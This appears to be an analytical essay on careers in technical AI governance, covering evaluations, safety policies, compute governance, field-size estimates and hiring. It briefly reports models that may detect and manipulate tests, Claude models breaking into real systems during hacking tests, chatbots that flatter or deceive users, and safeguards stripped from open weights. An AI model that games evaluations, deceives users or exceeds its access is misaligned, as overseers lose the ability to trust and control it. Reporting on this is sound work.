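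METR also helped give evaluations a role in company rules. In 2023 it introduced the idea behind frontier safety policies, in which a developer says in advance which capabilities would require stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. Evaluations also affect releases. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

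It is much harder to use evaluations to enforce a rule against a developer that disagrees. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission, and sometimes a government's. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its access to unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models after a White House hold (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can decline (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

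Ten days after that order, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". An evaluation could help to test that claim by giving the same tasks to models that anyone can already use. The government later lifted the restrictions without creating transparent rules for future releases, according to Kahn's *Fable and Mythos are back* (2026). The episode suggests that a government can act forcefully against a model without any agreed test for when it should.

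The tests have weaknesses that a developer's lawyer could exploit. A model that fails a dangerous task might have completed it with better instructions or more time, so failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. And if every new model passes a test, regulators can't use it to determine which models have crossed a threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

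Independence is another problem. A review panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were running evaluations, but judged the evaluations' validity weak and the external reviews "far from independent". By July 2026, five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

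To address some of this, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) calls for mandatory testing and a government agency with the authority to act on the results. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and promised a policy proposal on their funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026.

However, Reuel and colleagues note that broad access to AI systems can conflict with keeping them secure, and the case of the contractors who reached Mythos Preview shows how an outsider's access can go wrong. Testing can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests because a contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. An inspecting body would need good security before it could safely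 examine the most dangerous models.

Alongside evaluations, Baker's later note added AI control, cooperative AI and forecasts of hardware trends. AI control aims to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is untrustworthy. Cooperative AI draws on game theory, decision theory and machine learning to help AI systems avoid harmful failures to coordinate.

### Grantmaking and advising

People with technical skills can also get others to do the work. Baker argues that grantmakers and managers who know the subject are better at judging proposals, candidates and results, and at turning a vague need into a problem someone can start on right away. Once the problem is clear, contractors or prize competitors might solve it even if they don't care about AI governance.

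One example of this kind of organising is the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that Thiergart co-leads. In May 2025 it aimed to give American developers the option of level 5 security within three years. Thiergart takes the goal "make AI labs secure against China", which is too vague for an engineer to work on, and breaks it down into questions such as whether a company could still serve customers at level 5, and what a much simpler set of training software would look like. She advises people outside the companies to check that they are building things the companies' security teams say they need.

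Advisers help researchers and policymakers decide which technical assumptions to rely on, and Baker thought many could do this part-time. The software engineer who commented on the post wanted it to say much more about advising. In the engineer's experience, the field was so new that engineers had to do a lot of talking and translating before they could build anything, which partly meant learning how policymaking works and what constrains it.

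The example of model weight security suggests that the commenter was right. Thiergart argues that the rules for classified military work would not suit AI companies, because security clearances take too long for the industry, strict separation of information would slow research too much, and companies could not do without their many foreign engineers. A government official who didn't know this might assume that companies could copy those rules, and write a rule that they would evade or fail to meet. Thiergart also suggests giving companies cheaper electricity if they reach a certain security level, an idea that an engineer might miss without knowing what officials can offer.

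The commenter also warned that powerful people can use technical advisers for their own aims, and said the essay had a "big hole" where it should have discussed conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are difficult to avoid because the people who know most about a company's systems tend to work there. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its security levels, 14 were staff at frontier AI companies and another four had worked at one. Their knowledge probably made the levels more realistic, but the companies would have to pay for any security a regulator required.

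## The case for choosing this work, the post's influence and the jobs today

Baker spends far less of the essay arguing for these jobs than describing them. Baker argues that few people were doing the work, that technical skills help with it, and that it might do more good than alignment research. Citing one unnamed expert, Baker estimated that the field had the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time workers. Many more people did similar work without a focus on large-scale risks.

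A small field is attractive because the first people to work on a problem can usually pick the most useful projects, but newcomers have few people to learn from. Baker thought the work suited anyone who could make progress on "mostly uncharted problems in a tiny sub-field", and guessed in a footnote at what that takes: "courage? self-motivation? entrepreneurship? judgment? analytical skill? creativity?" Baker expected this might change within a few years, but advised readers not to wait, because someone had to do the early thinking.

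Baker thought the work especially promising if governance interventions tend to have more leverage than direct work on technical safety, but called that assumption "debatable" and did not argue for it. A rule can require every developer in a country to use a safety method, whereas a researcher may persuade only one company. But the rule achieves little if the method doesn't work, so each kind of work is more useful when other people are doing the other kind. Even if governance has more leverage on average, someone with an unusual talent for alignment research might do less good by moving into it.

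### How crowded the field is now

By April 2023 Baker's estimate had risen to 18–25 FTEs, according to the version of the essay that AI Safety Fundamentals hosts. Most of the increase came from hiring at ARC Evals and Epoch. Baker still knew of only a handful of people doing technical work in hardware engineering.

A few months later, *AI hardware*, by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, estimated the size of part of the field. In mid-2023, it put about 3–12 full-time equivalents (FTEs) on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and another 10–20 on other compute governance projects. That makes 13–32 FTEs on compute alone, about as many as Baker had counted in the whole field. Both estimates can be right if 80,000 Hours included policy researchers whose work was not very technical.

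McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the broadest recent count, puts AI safety as a whole at about 1,100 FTEs, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical safety research and 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese does not count technical governance workers separately but splits them between the two groups. Epoch, for example, has 5 FTEs listed as technical and 20 as non-technical.

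Four employers in those tables give a rough idea of how much the field has grown. METR has 31 FTEs, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour) has 19, the UK AI Security Institute has 50 evaluation staff, and Epoch has 25, for a total of 125. One more person would have added 7–13% to the field Baker described in 2022, but would add less than 1% to this group.

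| Date | Source | Who is counted | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Baker | Technical governance work on large-scale risks | 8–15 |
| April 2023 | AI Safety Fundamentals | The same | 18–25 |
| Mid-2023 | 80,000 Hours | Forecasting with a focus on hardware | 3–12 |
| Mid-2023 | 80,000 Hours | Other compute governance projects | 10–20 |
| September 2025 | McAleese | All AI safety work | About 1,100 |
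| September 2025 | Sum of four employers in McAleese's tables | METR, Apollo, UK evaluation staff, Epoch | 125 |

The 125 are not an update of Baker's figure. They include some people who study how models behave for its own sake, whom Baker's definition would leave out, and they omit chip researchers at think tanks, security engineers at AI companies and people who write standards. McAleese's numbers are also guesses, based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up since the 2022 version, and suggested that the present count might be 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size.

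A fairer comparison uses METR (formerly ARC Evals) and Epoch, which accounted for most of the growth by April 2023. In 2025, these two organizations alone had 56 FTEs, more than twice Baker's estimate for the entire field two years earlier. The field has therefore grown, though exactly how much is unknown.

How much this weakens the case for joining depends on how quickly returns diminish. If a field's progress rises with the logarithm of the number of people in it, the value of one more person is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number already there. A newcomer to a group of 125 would then contribute between a sixteenth and an eighth as much as a newcomer in 2022. This model assumes a fixed amount of useful work, but the amount has grown. For example, the EU's AI Act now requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, which no law did in 2022.

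The total also matters less to an individual than the number of people with the same speciality. An evaluation researcher now joins a field with several established employers, but a chip engineer may still be one of very few, since most of the growth anyone has counted was in evaluations and forecasting. According to the 80,000 Hours hardware review, some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among the people working to reduce existential risk.

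### Evidence that the post helped

The strongest sign of the essay's influence is its use in the AI Safety Fundamentals course, because people take such courses when they are deciding what to work on. 80,000 Hours also lists it as further reading in the hardware review. The forum's list of pages that link to it includes a June 2023 advertisement from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for a compute governance researcher. The list also includes a May 2026 survey of hiring, so people were still referring to the essay more than three years after it was published.

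Links to the essay show that it reached people who were choosing jobs, but not that it changed their choices. Some prominent recruiting material did not use it. In March 2024, 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* made much the same appeal and referred readers to a blog post by Lennart Heim for the reasons. The text of 80,000 Hours' current review of technical governance does not mention Baker's essay either.

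Academic citations offer less evidence of the post's influence. The bibliography of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists Baker's 2023 paper on nuclear verification but not the post, although Baker is a co-author. Reuel and colleagues cite several other blog posts there, so a rule against informal sources cannot explain the omission. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) has a title much like that of Baker's post, but its reference list has no entry under Baker's name.

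The field would probably have grown without the essay. A network already existed in 2022, and the post gives readers an email address, "technical-ai-governance", which another researcher had agreed to run for people doing related work. A month after the post appeared, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, which made chip performance a matter of national security. ChatGPT was released before the end of the year and brought AI to the attention of politicians and the public. Britain and the United States then set up public institutes to test models. In its 2024 advice on where technical people could find work, 80,000 Hours listed those two institutes and the jobs that the EU's AI Act would create. The essay did not create these jobs, but it may have helped some people notice them sooner.

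To find out more, someone would have to ask people in the field what led them there, or compare readers of the essay with similar people who never saw it. MATS has surveyed its alumni to estimate what difference its programme made, but nobody appears to have done the same for Baker's readers.

### Employers, skills and drawbacks

Someone who wanted this work in 2022 had to find or create a position. Baker warned that there were no "very streamlined career pipelines" and suggested that people take an introductory course, try a small project, write to researchers they didn't know, or ask a grantmaker to fund a period of study.

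By 2026 the work had become a recognised career. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recommends it as possibly the best way for a well-suited person to have a social impact, and uses chip export controls to show why governments need technical staff. The American rules of October 2022 restricted chips above a certain performance level. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to escape the rule. The difficulty was technical rather than a lack of support for the policy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close another gap, which let companies use restricted chips remotely.

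The work varies by employer. Auditors such as METR test models, and may later check compute use and security practices if laws require it. Think tanks publish proposals and brief officials. AI companies employ people to run evaluations, protect model weights and write internal safety policies. In the US government, the National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards and the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls. Some people also do classified work for intelligence agencies, often through contractors.

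For most of these jobs, a candidate should be comfortable with numbers, understand how AI systems are built and be able to follow a research paper. Programming skills also help. Beyond these basics, 80,000 Hours thinks the ability to explain a technical point to a senator's aide often matters more than being at the research frontier. A bachelor's degree in computer science can be enough to make someone valuable in Washington, and one widely read analysis of a specific problem can establish a newcomer as an expert. These requirements are less demanding than Baker implied in a footnote about courage and entrepreneurship, partly because an adviser in an existing office doesn't have to decide what the field should work on.

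Hardware work is more demanding, because people usually need years of study or work with chips before they have the expertise that governance lacks. 80,000 Hours suggests getting it at a company such as Nvidia. Such a job may speed up AI progress, and a well-paid engineer may find it hard to leave for a think tank. 80,000 Hours advises these engineers to save more than usual, or to donate whatever they earn above a set amount. It also warns that restricting access to compute could raise tensions between countries.

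Pay is a drawback throughout the field, and the gap with industry widens with seniority. Jobs that depend on political appointments or government grants are less secure. Some American jobs are open only to citizens, and some require a security clearance. People who like building things may dislike spending their days writing memos.

The 2024 position paper offers some evidence that governments struggle to recruit technical people. Fewer than 1% of American AI PhD graduates took government jobs, while more than 65% went to companies. But those figures come from a 2017 source, so they don't cover hiring since ChatGPT, and many technical governance jobs don't need a PhD. Reuel, Soder and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the American aviation regulator didn't fully understand the flight-control software, which was wrongly classed as low-risk and escaped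 closer scrutiny.

The same paper suggests ways to help without changing careers, such as joining a standards committee, answering a government's request for comments, or spending a sabbatical in a policy role. Academics who do this may progress more slowly towards tenure. For people who want to move full-time, the paper names TechCongress and Horizon, two fellowships that place people in American policy jobs.

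### Who gets hired

Fellowships like these are the largest practical change since 2022. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published and private evidence on hiring, counts roughly 15 to 20 that prepare people for governance and policy work and estimates that several hundred people complete them each year. Fellowships in AI safety research are a larger group, with 2,000 to 2,500 graduates expected in 2026. Many of these research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

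Although places are scarce, at least a few governance fellowships received plenty of applications and still took fewer people than they had room for. Suitable candidates may be hard to find, or selection may be poor. Reviewers with thousands of applications to read have little time for each, and even good hiring tests predict job performance only moderately well.

Interviews with employers help to explain why they reject so many applicants while complaining of shortages. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many of their organisations had few senior researchers, each of whom could supervise only a few juniors, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. They trusted a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with the candidate more than publications or interviews. Newcomers therefore need a fellowship largely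 to get to know someone who can vouch for them.

80,000 Hours says there are far more roles open than people qualified to fill them. The shortage is mainly of experienced people, so many beginners still find no job. Automation may widen this gap in demand between experienced people and beginners. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as experienced engineers got more done with AI agents.

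In governance, the interviewees described knowledge of government as the main gap. Many strong technical candidates did not know which agencies existed or how officials made policy, and they could not learn enough about this by reading. MATS recommends placing people directly in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. It interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical safety, so the finding about governance is less certain, but it agrees with the software engineer who told Baker in 2022 that people need to learn how policymaking works.

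Security specialists have better prospects. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and very few programmes train people to use those skills in AI safety. Future demand is hard to predict, according to the same survey, because of the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos.

This is weak evidence for a career decision. The survey's author had been in AI safety for only four months and found almost no public information on what governance organisations want. The most thorough public account dated from 2023.

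### Two later appeals

Between mid-2024 and early 2025, a contractor for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote *Techies Wanted*, an appeal to the same kind of reader as Baker's essay. It recommends much of the same research: evaluations, compute governance, information security and forecasting. It also adds jobs that the 2022 essay left out, including congressional staffer, civil servant and technology journalist.

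The contractor sees two problems that technical people could help with. Many policy proposals leave the technical details for someone else to work out, and many policymakers don't understand the technology well enough. One influential policymaker reportedly did not know that retraining an existing model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to build it. Anyone who can download a model's weights can therefore remove its safeguards without much compute. After learning this, the policymaker came to favour restrictions on releasing some models openly. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how an adviser with modest technical knowledge could affect a decision without building anything.

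The contractor also says that most of these roles do not need unusually good social skills. But the employers MATS interviewed thought that social skills, such as building relationships with opponents and accepting partial wins, distinguished successful policy candidates from equally analytical people who struggled.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* is closer to Baker's idea and makes a bolder claim for it. Steinhardt argues that technical people can do the most good by building technology that changes developers' incentives, because safety research inside a company is subject to commercial pressure and policy work means competing with experienced political operators. Baker had left out this argument about leverage. It also conflicts with *Techies Wanted*, which argues that policy jobs badly need technical people.

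Steinhardt relies on examples from other fields. Infrared imaging from space made methane leaks visible, and the EU later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk normal before it became compulsory. Steinhardt concludes that AI work should aim to measure behaviour that nobody can yet compare reliably and to make oversight cheap. METR often spends person-months on one set of evaluations, so better tools could make such testing much more common.

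Steinhardt expects some of this technology to work without any rule, whereas Baker concentrates on making rules enforceable. If a public ranking showed which models flattered or deceived their users most, companies might compete to improve, as carmakers did once buyers could compare fuel efficiency. That would depend on customers caring about the result, and many people may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. The historical cases are also all successes. Estimating how often measurement leads to regulation would require including problems that people measured well but governments ignored.

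Both appeals come from interested parties. Steinhardt founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, and the essay recommends working there. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for *Techies Wanted*. It is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, has given money to MATS, and probably provides more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. These organisations know the field well, but their agreement that it needs more people is weaker evidence than agreement among several independent employers would be.
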